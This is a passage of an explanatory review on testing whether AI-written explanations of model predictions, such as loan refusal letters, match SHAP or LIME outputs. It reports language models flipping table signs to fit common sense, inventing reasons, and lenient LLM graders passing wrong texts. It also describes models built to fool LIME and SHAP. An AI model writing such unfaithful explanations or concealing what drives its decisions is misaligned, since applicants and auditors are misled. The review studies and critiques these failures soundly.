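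Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, found both patterns in one experiment. They had a language model grade 86 accounts of what AI agents had done while answering questions with tools such as web search. When the grader compared each account with a structured report of the agent's steps, it flagged 14 of the 16 accounts that people had found unfaithful to the agent's log, along with 20 of the other 70. The grader rated overall quality far too highly, and caught only 11 of the 33 accounts that people considered poor. It approved of 83% of the accounts that a language model had written directly from the log, while people approved of 22%.

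A bank could tolerate the false alarms in the faithfulness test, since a rejected letter only needs a rewrite. Asking the grader a general question about quality would be a bad way to screen letters, because the grader seems to give higher scores for the same fluency that could mislead the applicant.

### Extracting the claims

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) use a language model for this check only to extract what the text says about each feature. The model, GPT-4o, gets the text and a list of the features, but not the SHAP values. For each feature in the text, it records how important the feature seems (its rank), whether it raised or lowered the prediction (its sign), its value if the text gives one, and any assumption about why it matters. A program then compares the ranks, signs and values with the table, but doesn't check the assumptions.

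The score is the share of extracted entries that are correct:

$$A = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j \in E}\delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

Here *x_j* is the extracted entry for feature *j*, *x_j\** is the correct entry, and δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *E* is the set of features for which the extraction model found an entry. The program calculates this separately for ranks, signs and values to give rank, sign and value accuracy.

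Suppose the bank now uses a model with four features, and the applicant receives this invented text:

> Your low income of £18,000 raised the predicted risk most, followed by your debts of £30,000. Your long time in the same job lowered the risk. Your savings raised it slightly.

| Feature | Rank: table / text | Sign: table / text | Value: table / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 / 2 | + / + | £40,000 / £30,000 |
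| Income | 2 / 1 | + / + | £18,000 / £18,000 |
| Years in job | 3 / 3 | − / − | 9 / not stated |
| Savings | 4 / 4 | − / + | £3,000 / not stated |

The text swaps debt and income. This one mistake puts two of the four features in the wrong place, so rank accuracy is 2/4 = 0.5. One of the four signs is wrong, so sign accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75. One of the two values in the text is right, so value accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5.

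He and Martens use almost the same measures, but they count an unstated value as correct:

$$A = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

*M* is the number of texts and *n* the number of features in each. The mark *a_ij* is 1 if the entry is correct or missing, and 0 if it is wrong. Value accuracy for the invented text rises to 3/4 = 0.75. Counting missing values as correct is reasonable, since "high debts" is a good way to describe £40,000. But a text whose only value is wrong would score 0 under the first formula and 0.75 under the second. Value accuracies from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and a writer can improve the score under He and Martens's formula by leaving out numbers.

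These measures also miss some mistakes. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ignore any feature that the model doesn't have when calculating them, so inventing one doesn't lower a text's scores. And if the text had left out savings, its sign accuracy would have risen from 0.75 to 1.

To see whether the method catches errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features, had GPT-4o write 60 narratives from the shuffled tables, and checked them against the original tables. The method flagged all 60. They assumed all the narratives were wrong and did not check them individually. A shuffle also misplaces the values of at least two features, and often more, so the test doesn't show how reliably the method would catch a single small error.

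To test for the opposite error, flagging a correct narrative, they used 60 narratives that members of their own team had written. The method flagged eight. On inspection, seven of these contained real mistakes or were too vague to give a clear rank or sign, so the method wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct narratives. Even though the researchers knew exactly what the task required, more than one in ten of their narratives were faulty or unclear.

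The four language models in the study, all from 2024, got at least 96% of the signs and values right. Ranks were harder, with accuracies from 82% for Llama 3 to up to 97.5% for GPT-4o, and the human writers scored about 95%. Detailed instructions raised every model's rank accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points over a short prompt containing the same data.

Comparing a text with a human-written one cannot replace this check. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues inverted the order and signs in the SHAP tables, the resulting narratives were false almost throughout. But because the words were still mostly the same, the narratives' similarity to the human texts fell by at most about 0.01, from about 0.93 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

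### Fixed rules

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, propose three tests that a text must pass before anyone reads it. It passes the membership test if it includes only factors the writer was given. It passes the direction test if it describes each factor as raising or lowering the risk in line with the explainer's output, and the coverage test if it mentions the largest factor.

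They applied these tests to their own credit-risk system, trained on public data about loan applications. The system averages SHAP and LIME scores and passes the top four factors to a language model, stating in words whether each one raises or lowers the predicted risk. In the case they audited, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% risk of default.

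The text attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan to start a venture. According to the scores, age, income and the venture had all lowered the risk, and age wasn't among the top four factors. The text never mentioned the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect and is an obvious concern when someone wants to borrow a year's income. The text therefore failed all three tests, although it was fluent and put the applicant in the correct risk category.

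This is a single case, and the text was written by phi-2, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case can't establish an error rate. Larger models do much better. In the 100 narratives that He and Martens started from, about 4% of the signs were wrong. The audited case is another example of a language model departing from its prompt, which had given the right directions.

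Pratama and Tseng recommend that a lender run the three tests on every text and send a template letter if the text fails any of them. They say the tests take microseconds and need no further calls to a language model, which seems too optimistic for free text. A word search can find "income", but it can't easily tell whether "despite a good income" means that income raised the risk or lowered it. "Home ownership status" could refer to either of two columns in their data, one for tenants and one for owners. A program can't assume the usual direction either, because income raised the risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the others. The direction test would probably need an extraction model, or a text in a format that a program can read.

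In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a language model write about how the importance of features in a stock-prediction model has changed over six months. The language model must also list its claims in a structured form, each with the identifier of its evidence. A program looks up the evidence and checks whether the claim matches.

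They also tested whether a language model makes fewer mistakes when a program does the calculations first. With only the raw monthly numbers, 70% of Qwen3-32B's claims were correct. This rose to 90% when the prompt also contained each feature's change and trend, and to 99.6% when it also listed which features had overtaken which. Adding the changes and trends was enough to raise the accuracy of claims about trends from 34% to 99%. For a loan letter, a program could similarly work out the ranking, the directions and whether each value is above average before the language model writes the text.

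A rule check can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read the prose of 400 narratives and decide whether a feature's importance had gone up or down. It got 399 right, so the prose was clear and correct. The rule check scored the same narratives at only 86%. In every case it failed, the writer had listed the claim under "change", but the program looked for it under "trend". The opposite error is also possible, because a program that checks only the list of claims can pass a narrative whose prose contradicts that list.

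The texts in this experiment were accurate but not very good as narratives. Claude Opus 5 gave them about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation. Kim and colleagues think that tying every claim to a piece of evidence may leave the language model less freedom to connect the facts, which was the reason for using one.

### Repair loops

Checking a narrative for mistakes can also help to correct them. He and Martens built a loop in which one language model writes a narrative and an evaluator extracts its ranks, signs and values. The evaluator compares these with the SHAP table and reports any errors. The writing model then revises the narrative, and the evaluator checks it again.

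In the basic design, the report gives only the feature and the type of error, such as a wrong value for savings. A more elaborate design adds a critic that explains what to change, such as moving a feature up or turning a positive influence into a negative one. He and Martens also tried a coherence critic, which checks the prose for awkward transitions and contradictions.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the basic design, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. (An earlier check of the same narratives found 31 rather than 30 because the extraction varies slightly between runs.) The results for all five language models after two revisions were as follows.

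| Language model | Basic design | With a critic that explains corrections | With a coherence critic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude and GPT-5 could apparently find the right entry in the SHAP table themselves once told where the error was. The other three models did better with explicit corrections. When He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, most models stopped improving after the second.

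The coherence critic worsened the results for every model. With Claude, rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860 over the two revisions. The critic sometimes suggested discussing similar features together, which broke the order of importance, or reversing a feature's stated influence to agree with common sense. Some of its suggestions were good, such as deleting "slightly" from a narrative that said the most influential factor had "slightly" raised a student's chances.

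But the comparison puts the coherence critic at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the other designs stopped revising as soon as a narrative was faithful. With the coherence critic, every narrative went through both revisions, so faithful ones could pick up new errors. An improvement would be to edit for style first and run the evaluator last, though He and Martens did not test this.

Many of the remaining errors were ambiguous wording rather than real mistakes. One narrative about a football match discussed the features in the right order but said the second had "slightly" improved the team's chances and the third had given a "minor" boost. The evaluator could not tell which effect was larger. In the basic design, Claude solved the problem by calling them the second and third most important factors. This wording is a bit plodding, but it would probably help human readers too.

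He and Martens also had five language models extract the claims and vote on the result. This cut Claude's unfaithful narratives from 3 to 1. With DeepSeek and the critic that explains corrections, the number rose from 5 to 9, probably because DeepSeek was the best of the five at extraction and the others outvoted it.

A weakness of the low error counts is that the same evaluator guides the revisions and does the final count. A narrative with a mistake that the evaluator can't detect will pass every round and count as faithful. He and Martens examined the narratives that the evaluator still flagged at the end. They considered it unnecessary to examine the ones it had passed, because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had found that no wrong narrative got through in their test. That test used shuffled tables, so it would be worth having people check a sample of the passed narratives.

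The same caution applies to a result from Mermigkis and colleagues, who sent 65 faulty texts back to the writer with the verifier's objections. With three of the four pairs of models, the verifier accepted 63 of them within ten attempts. But a verifier can accept a text that is still wrong. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 200 of 209 wrong texts, and a verifier that lenient would produce a high repair rate even if few of the texts had been corrected.

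Repairs also take time. Mermigkis and colleagues estimate that each text takes five to seven calls to a language model and about three minutes on their hardware. At that speed, a single machine would take about 200 days to produce 100,000 loan letters. Sending a template whenever the first text fails would be much faster.

### When a matching text still misleads

A text can pass all of these checks and still mislead the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME mostly agreed on which ten features mattered most overall, but not on their order. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Averaging the two sets of scores can produce an order that neither explainer gave. A narrative that follows this order exactly would have a rank accuracy of 1, but it's unclear what the applicant would learn from it.

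Pratama and Tseng's data also include a loan grade from A to G, which the lender assigns. They say this grade already reflects the applicant's past defaults. Their model relies heavily on the grade and hardly uses the separate record of past defaults, which ranks sixteenth of seventeen features by SHAP. In a simple linear model trained on the same data, that record is one of the strongest predictors.

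A narrative written from the SHAP values would therefore mention the poor grade and leave out the defaults. It would pass the membership, direction and coverage tests, but Pratama and Tseng note that it could be accurate about the model and still mislead readers about the decision. An applicant with an old default on file would learn that the grade was the problem, but not what had lowered it or whether the record of the default was correct. The SHAP table doesn't include how the bank assigns grades, so the bank would have to add that information to explain the grade.

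## What does domain knowledge add, and what can it distort?

Most explanations need some domain knowledge, such as how a bank assigns loan grades. A doctor who reads that an enzyme level added 0.1 to a patient's risk will also want to know how the enzyme relates to the liver. But she may mistake this medical background for the model's reasoning.

Designers of expert systems faced this problem long before anyone used language models to write explanations. These programs apply if-then rules, which engineers usually write after interviewing specialists.

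### Reconstructive explanation

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for diagnosing and treating infections, explained its conclusions by translating its rules into English. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Diez (2004) describe two commands that doctors could use to see these rules. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for information about an organism, typing "WHY" displayed the rule that required that information. If MYCIN concluded that the organism was pneumococcus, typing "HOW" displayed the rules behind that conclusion.

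Such a trace is faithful because it shows the rules the program actually used. But Lacave and Diez point out that a long chain of rules rarely reads as a coherent argument. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it.

They proposed instead that a second program build the explanation. They argued that people who explain how they solved a problem leave out many steps and sometimes add arguments that played no part in the solution. In their prototype, REX, the expert system solves the problem and produces clues about its reasoning. A filter selects which clues to pass on. An explanation module then uses its own knowledge of the subject to find a line of argument that fits these clues and leads from the data to the expert system's conclusion. Another module puts the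 argument into English. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, took the same approach in manufacturing.

The filter controls how far the explanation can depart from the reasoning. Suppose an old lending system has three rules. Repayments above 40% of income mean a strained budget, an applicant without a guarantor is unsecured, and the bank refuses anyone who is both strained and unsecured. A trace would print all three rules. If the filter passes on the strained budget and the missing guarantor, the explanation has to cover both: "Your repayments leave little money for unexpected bills, and nobody has agreed to pay if you can't." If it passes on only the refusal, the module might produce an explanation that the applicant started their job three months ago, which is a sensible reason to refuse a loan but played no part in the lending system's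 decision.

An explanation like this is a rationalisation. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, held that the text must come directly from the knowledge that the system used to solve the problem. They ruled out templates because nobody can guarantee that prewritten sentences will still be accurate after the program changes. REX breaks their rule by design. Pointing out that people explain things this way is a weak defence, since people rationalise too. A medical student who wants to know why a diagnosis makes sense may lose little, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal would end up disputing reasons the system didn't use.

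In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected on more practical grounds that REX's second program has to repeat much of the expert system's work. They had the expert system record facts for the explanation as it reasoned. Their example system recommends security measures for computer systems. Internally, it connects each defence to its location, the damage it prevents, where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would disable the defence. The explanation only needs to state which defence prevents which damage. The resulting text explains that the recommended measures block an illegal login, which could otherwise allow someone to modify a data file. This text is much simpler than the reasoning, but its facts come from that reasoning rather than from a second attempt at the problem.

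A neural network has no rules to trace. An explainer such as SHAP can give clues about which features mattered, but the reasons they mattered have to come from another source, so any narrative that includes those reasons is partly a reconstruction.

### Ontologies that select the features

An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. For example, it might define a loan applicant as a person who has applied for a loan, and list male and female under gender. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) use an ontology to make explanations easier to follow. Their method, Trepan Reloaded, builds a decision tree that imitates an opaque model. It gives priority to general concepts, which they expected to be more familiar to readers.

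The original method, Trepan, treats the opaque model as an oracle. It generates artificial cases, asks the model to classify them, and looks for the question that best separates the outcomes. The usual measure for this is information gain:

$$IG(X, S) = H(S) - \sum_j \frac{|S_j|}{|S|}\,H(S_j)$$

Here *S* is a group of cases, *S_j* is the part of the group with value *j* for feature *X*, and the entropy *H* measures how mixed the outcomes are. With two possible outcomes, it is 0 if all cases have the same outcome and 1 if they are split evenly. Trepan Reloaded then reduces the gain for features that are too specific:

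$$IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log |\text{sub}(X)|}{\log |\text{sub}(T)|}, \qquad IG'(X, S) = (1 - IC(X))\,IG(X, S)$$

*sub(X)* is the set of concepts that fall under *X*, including *X* itself and an empty concept, and *sub(T)* is the set of all concepts in the ontology. In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has 2 concepts in its set, so its *IC* is 0.73 and it would keep 27% of its gain. Gender has 4 and would keep 54%. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero, however well it separates the outcomes.

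These weights depend on how finely the ontology's author divides each concept. In the small example, debt keeps 27% of its gain if it has nothing under it. If the author adds car loans, mortgages and overdrafts under it, debt keeps 58% and becomes more likely to appear in the tree, even though the opaque model hasn't changed.

To test the trees, Confalonieri and colleagues trained one neural network on loan applications and another on heart disease data. They showed 63 volunteers trees built with and without an ontology, but didn't tell them which was which.

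| Task | Correct without ontology | Correct with ontology | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tree to classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Decide whether a statement about the tree is true | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action that would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The volunteers did better with the ontology on every task, and the advantage in the first two remained after the researchers accounted for the trees' size. However, the volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. 28 had a doctorate and 47 already knew something about decision trees, so they were not typical loan applicants.

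More importantly, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the tree, whether or not it was true of the neural network. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so no tree built with it could include either. One statement in the study was that an applicant's education can affect the outcome. For a tree without education, the correct answer is that it can't, even if the network relies on education. The ontology also favoured gender in the small loan tree, because gender is a more general concept than being married or self-employed. An applicant could understand this tree correctly and still misunderstand why the bank refused the loan.

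The ontology barely reduced how often the trees agreed with the networks, from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.3% to 88.2% for heart disease. But a tree can reproduce a model's decisions while relying on different features from the model, as Rudin's rule based on race showed.

If a bank turned a path through such a tree into a letter, every condition in the letter would come from the tree, which imitates the model. The ontology would determine what the letter could not mention, though it would add no sentences of its own. Comparing the letter with the tree would not reveal these omissions. The bank could avoid the worst omissions by first giving every input feature a place in the ontology.

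An ontology can also help make an explanation more faithful. Doctor XAI, a method that Confalonieri and colleagues review, explains a neural network that uses patients' medical histories to predict when they will next see a doctor. The method uses a standard classification of diseases to find patients similar to the one whose prediction is being explained, and creates variants of their histories by hiding groups of related diagnoses. Then it fits a decision tree to the network's predictions for these variants and extracts a rule from the tree. Such rules can match the network's predictions better than rules from randomly altered histories, perhaps because the variants are more realistic. The ontology only helps to choose the histories, and the rule's conditions come from the network's predictions for them.

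*OCCAM* (2026), a method for image classifiers, goes further and builds the ontology from the model's behavior. It stores a score for how much each concept contributed to the classification of each image, along with evidence such as edited versions of the image. The program links concepts to classes only when it combines these scores. If a classifier recognized grebes by the water around them, the ontology could include a link between water and grebes, which a bird expert would probably leave out.

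### Reasons from the literature

Ontologies can organise features, but a reader who asks why a feature matters needs a written explanation. *Human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry using explainable machine learning* (Wellawatte and Schwaller, 2025) presents XpertAI, which trains a model on chemical data and uses SHAP or LIME to find the features that most influence its predictions across the whole dataset. It then searches a collection of scientific papers for relevant passages and gives them to GPT-4o, which writes an explanation with citations. By default, XpertAI explains a model it trained itself, so a chemist who already uses another model would have to adapt the code.

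In one test, Wellawatte and Schwaller gave XpertAI 45 papers and data on the toxicity of 1,478 molecules. SHAP identified three features, including tertiary amines, a group of nitrogen compounds. The claim that tertiary amines are associated with toxicity in this dataset therefore comes from the toxicity model. GPT-4o's explanation also included the claim that they may react with certain sites in biological systems, which comes from general chemistry. The toxicity model received only yes-or-no answers about each molecule's structure and had no information about such reactions.

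Wellawatte and Schwaller note that the explanation agrees with two reviews that XpertAI hadn't been given, but the agreement is rather loose. The reviews link toxicity to aromatic amines and nitro groups, while SHAP identified tertiary amines, atoms bonded to three oxygen atoms, and single bonds between carbon and oxygen. With enough literature, a writer can probably find some support for almost any feature.

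XpertAI sometimes flags when it has found no support for an explanation in the documents it searched. In a test on porous materials, SHAP ranked a measure called "symmetry function G1" among the main influences on pore size. XpertAI's output said that G1 might affect how the atoms are arranged, but that the documents contained no explicit relationship. A reader can therefore treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

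Such a caveat may be missing from the rest of the text. Wellawatte and Schwaller included a case that they expected to fail, with flammability data on only 79 compounds, along with just 15 papers. None of the papers explicitly connected any of the selected features with flammability. XpertAI's output included this caveat for one feature, yet it also stated that all of them "play significant roles" and ended with the promise of a comprehensive understanding. Both of its citations were accurate, but a citation can support a general statement about molecules without showing that the model has learned anything true about flammability.

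Five graduate students in chemistry compared XpertAI's explanations with SHAP plots and with answers from ChatGPT, which had no access to the SHAP results. On average they gave XpertAI high scores, but in the flammability case they preferred ChatGPT on everything except specificity to the data. XpertAI also scored relatively low in the toxicity case. Wellawatte and Schwaller think this is because experts are better at judging general chemistry than patterns in a particular dataset. If so, the students may have marked down explanations that were true of the model but unfamiliar to them.

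The study's measure of precision is whether five runs of the system agree on the direction of each feature's effect. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the direction is right, since the system could get it wrong all five times.

In medicine, where *NEURON* also uses retrieved texts, clinical guidelines can take the place of chemistry papers. For the patient whose predicted hypertension the model attributes to cholesterol, family history, age and weight, the explainer supplies these four factors and their directions. An added statement that excess weight makes the heart work harder would come from medical knowledge. A guideline might also recommend eating less salt, and a writer could easily list salt among the causes even though the model has no data on the patient's diet. Pratama and Tseng's membership test would catch this error. It is harder to notice when a guideline's definition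 of "high" cholesterol differs from the level at which the model's prediction starts to rise.

### When the writer corrects the model

Besides adding reasons, general knowledge can lead a language model to change what the explainer found. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues discovered this with the inverted SHAP tables they had used to test similarity scores. They took the four most important features for each case, reversed their order of importance and flipped the sign of each SHAP value, but kept the features' values, averages and descriptions the same. In one example, the table implied that scoring five goals had reduced a football team's chances of winning an award.

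A writer that followed the inverted table would report almost every sign as the opposite of the original. The four language models got at most about 4% of the signs wrong with correct tables, so a similar share should match the original by mistake when the tables are inverted. The actual shares were much higher.

| Language model | Signs restored, all three datasets | Signs restored, credit data |
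|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29–31% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24–27% | 34% |
| Mistral Large | 15–18% | 21% |

The ranges cover four repeated runs with 60 narratives each. Apparently, the language models often wrote what seemed sensible instead of following the table. They did not do this with the order of importance, where only about 1–6% of the ranks matched the original. This is unsurprising, because we know from common sense that failing a class is bad for a student's prospects, but not whether it matters more than missing lessons.

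In the student data, the language models restored the sign of the number of past failures more often than that of any other feature. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that it is especially hard to explain why more failures would help. They connect this to a known tendency of language models to favor what they learned in training over contradictory information in a prompt. Their prompt may have encouraged this by asking the models to briefly suggest why each feature had its effect. It would be interesting to repeat the test without this request.

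GPT-4o also extracted the signs from the finished narratives, which weakens the test. If a narrative contained the absurd claim that failures had helped, GPT-4o might have "corrected" it during extraction. People could check some of the narratives to see how often this happened. The language models are also from 2024, and newer ones may follow a strange table more closely. But the tendency hasn't disappeared, since He and Martens's coherence critic suggested similar corrections in 2026.

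These corrections do the most harm when the opaque model has learned something odd. The explanation from Forrest and colleagues' template showed that delayed payments had counted slightly in favour of granting a loan. A language model might have written instead that they counted against the applicant. A loan officer would have found that reasonable and had no reason to investigate.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 signs in a bank's SHAP tables are odd, and that the writer reverses 30% of these but only 1% of the others. It then makes about 16 mistakes, for a sign accuracy of 98.4%. This sounds excellent, but 6 of the 20 findings that the bank most needed to see have vanished. (The 30% is only a guess for this situation. In the test every sign was inverted, and a writer might treat one odd sign among sensible ones differently.)

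Checking the signs against the table will catch these reversals, but it won't help when the writer keeps an odd sign and invents a reason for it. For example, the writer might explain that delayed payments improved the applicant's chances because they show a long relationship with the bank. The sign matches the table, but the invented reason makes a likely fault in the model look like an insight.

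### Checking and marking assumptions

The invented reason is an assumption, so there is nothing in the SHAP table to compare it with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to identify bad assumptions with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$PPL = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

*N* is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and *p_i* is the probability that the language model gives to token *i* given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. A less likely sentence has a higher perplexity. For Llama 3 8B, the small language model they used, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

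They first rewrote 47 assumptions from narratives by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them, which looked promising. It fell most for a sentence about students' social lives, which could arguably help or hurt grades.

The method then failed on full narratives. Inverted tables should have led the language models to write stranger assumptions, raising the perplexity. Instead, perplexity fell for Llama 3 and Mistral Large in all four runs and showed no consistent change for GPT-4o and Claude. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think this happened because the models tended to produce plausible assumptions, whereas the researchers' own changes had often just reversed a sensible statement. The restored signs may also have contributed, since a model that has restored the sensible sign can give a sensible reason for it.

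Even a perfect version of this check would measure only how plausible an assumption is. Perplexity can be low for a common myth and high for a surprising medical fact, and it is also affected by spelling and unusual wording. A true assumption can also be irrelevant to the model's prediction.

It therefore seems better to mark assumptions than to try to score them. Since the extraction model already lists the assumptions, a program could move them into a separate part of the text. For the applicant with a 70% risk, the bank might write:

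> The model estimates your risk of default at 70%, compared with 20% for an average applicant. Your high debts account for 35 points of the difference and your low income for 15.
>
> People with large repayments often have less money for unexpected bills. This is general background and does not come from the model.

This is less fluent than a single story, but the applicant can see which statements to check against the bank's records. Adding "may" or "possibly" to an assumption is less clear, because readers could think the model is uncertain. When the background comes from a guideline or a paper, the text should also name it so that a doctor can look it up, and the reference must be real. In Wellawatte and Schwaller's tests, Llama 3.1 sometimes labelled its own citations as hypothetical, which discloses the problem but gives a doctor no source to check.

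How much background to include depends on what the reader will use it for. A chemist looking for new hypotheses may want plenty, as long as each addition is marked. In a refusal letter, the bank could leave out the sentence about unexpected bills, since it doesn't help the applicant contest the decision or improve their chances. But the bank can look up why it assigned the loan grade, so it should tell the applicant about the old default as a fact from its records, and a language model doesn't need to guess the reason.

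## Does the text match the model?

Suppose a SHAP table ranks low income first, and the bank's letter names income as the main reason for a refusal. Income may only have raised the predicted risk from 60% to 95%, while the bank refuses everyone above 40%. The applicant could then find a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again. Comparing the letter with the table can't reveal this problem because the two match, so someone has to check the letter against the model itself.

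### Explainers that disagree

The choice of explainer can change what an applicant reads in a letter. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models to customers and managers. Of these, 22 almost always use several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards denial according to one explainer and towards approval according to another.

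The data scientists didn't expect the numbers to match, because explainers measure different things. They did expect the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. For the *k* most important features in two explanations, feature agreement is the share that appears in both:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)|}{k}$$

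Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement only shared features with the same sign. In an invented loan case with more features, the top three might be:

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (+) | Debt (+) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Savings (−) |
| 3 | Savings (+) | Years in job (−) |

Debt and savings appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same position and the same sign in both, so rank agreement and sign agreement are each 1/3. A letter based on SHAP would tell the applicant that their savings raised the risk, while one based on LIME would say that their savings lowered it. Each letter would accurately report its explainer's output.

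Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features compared with 7 for COMPAS. It was even stronger for a classifier of news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. But SHAP and LIME had a rank agreement of 0.85 on photographs when both used the same large image regions.

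Two explainers can disagree and both be correct. Unlike SHAP, some of the explainers measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. In a model made of decision trees, a tiny change in debt may have no effect even though a large one reverses the decision. A letter that names "the main reason" hides the fact that the reason depends on what the explainer measures.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to find out how they chose between them. In about a third of the answers, participants preferred one explainer for its theory or publication date, and in another third they preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation fits the model better. Choosing by intuition is especially worrying because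 it selects for plausibility even before the explanation is put into words.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explainers disagree about a model. This would make explanations more consistent, but two explainers can still agree on a wrong answer.

### Unstable and misleading explainers

Even a single explainer can give different answers about the same case if it samples too few groups of features. The seven COMPAS features form only 128 groups, so Krishna and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values. The 20 features in the credit data form about a million groups, so they used a sample of 3,000 after checking that a larger one would hardly change the result. A bank that skips this check might get a different main reason for the same decision each time it runs the explainer.

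Some explainers also give very different explanations when the input changes slightly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Ghorbani and colleagues in which small changes greatly altered the explanation but not the prediction. A loan applicant who corrects their income by £10 might then be refused again but given a different reason.

Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can also deliberately mislead explainers. They built models that decided real cases wholly or largely by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations for them. In the German credit data, the model's decisions were based on gender, but for most applicants the explanation ranked loan instalments relative to income as the top feature. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The deception is possible because both explainers test a model on artificially altered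 cases, and its results on those cases may reveal little about how it treats real people.

A language model could summarise these explanations accurately, and a woman refused credit because of her gender would still read that her instalments were too high. Researchers have since worked on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator could check more directly by comparing the decisions for real men and women, which would have exposed the credit model whatever its explanations looked like.

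### What would make a text faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning process. But nobody has a standard way to define that process for a neural network or to compare it with a text. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests of faithfulness rely on three often unstated assumptions.

| Assumption | Test based on it | Problem |
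|---|---|---|
| Models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | An explainer fails if it gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions | A rule based on race can imitate a model that never uses race |
| A model reasons similarly about similar cases that get similar predictions | Change a case slightly and see whether the explanation stays about the same | The test can expose a bad explainer, but proving one good would take a huge number of cases |
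| Some features matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Remove the most important features and see whether the prediction changes | Features often interact |

The last of these tests is easy to try on the applicant with a low income, high debts and a 70% risk. If the explainer ranks debt first, replacing the applicant's debt with the average should change the prediction a lot, and the risk does fall by 40 points to 30%. Researchers also run the test in reverse, keeping only the top feature. With the applicant's real debt and an average income, the risk is 50%, so debt alone is enough for a refusal. Income fails both tests, because replacing it only lowers the risk to 50%, which is still a refusal, and keeping only income gives 30%, which would get the applicant the loan.

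The assumption behind this test is still false here, because income matters more when debt is high. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse it. The tests give useful evidence about how the model behaves, but models that calculate in many different ways could pass them. For a loan applicant, the model's behaviour probably matters most.

None of these tests involves asking people whether the explanation is good, because readers can't judge faithfulness without already understanding the model. In Forrest and colleagues' text, delayed payments helped the applicant. A loan officer would probably rate that text lower than a false one in which delayed payments hurt the applicant.

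For the same reason, people can't write correct explanations to train a program on. They also shouldn't judge an explanation by whether it supports the right answer. If a model rejects a reliable borrower for a silly reason, a faithful explanation has to include that reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep looking for single cases where an explainer fails, since there will always be some. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. A bank might find that its explanations work well for salaried applicants but badly for the self-employed, and have an employee write the letters for the second group.

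### Predicting what the model will do

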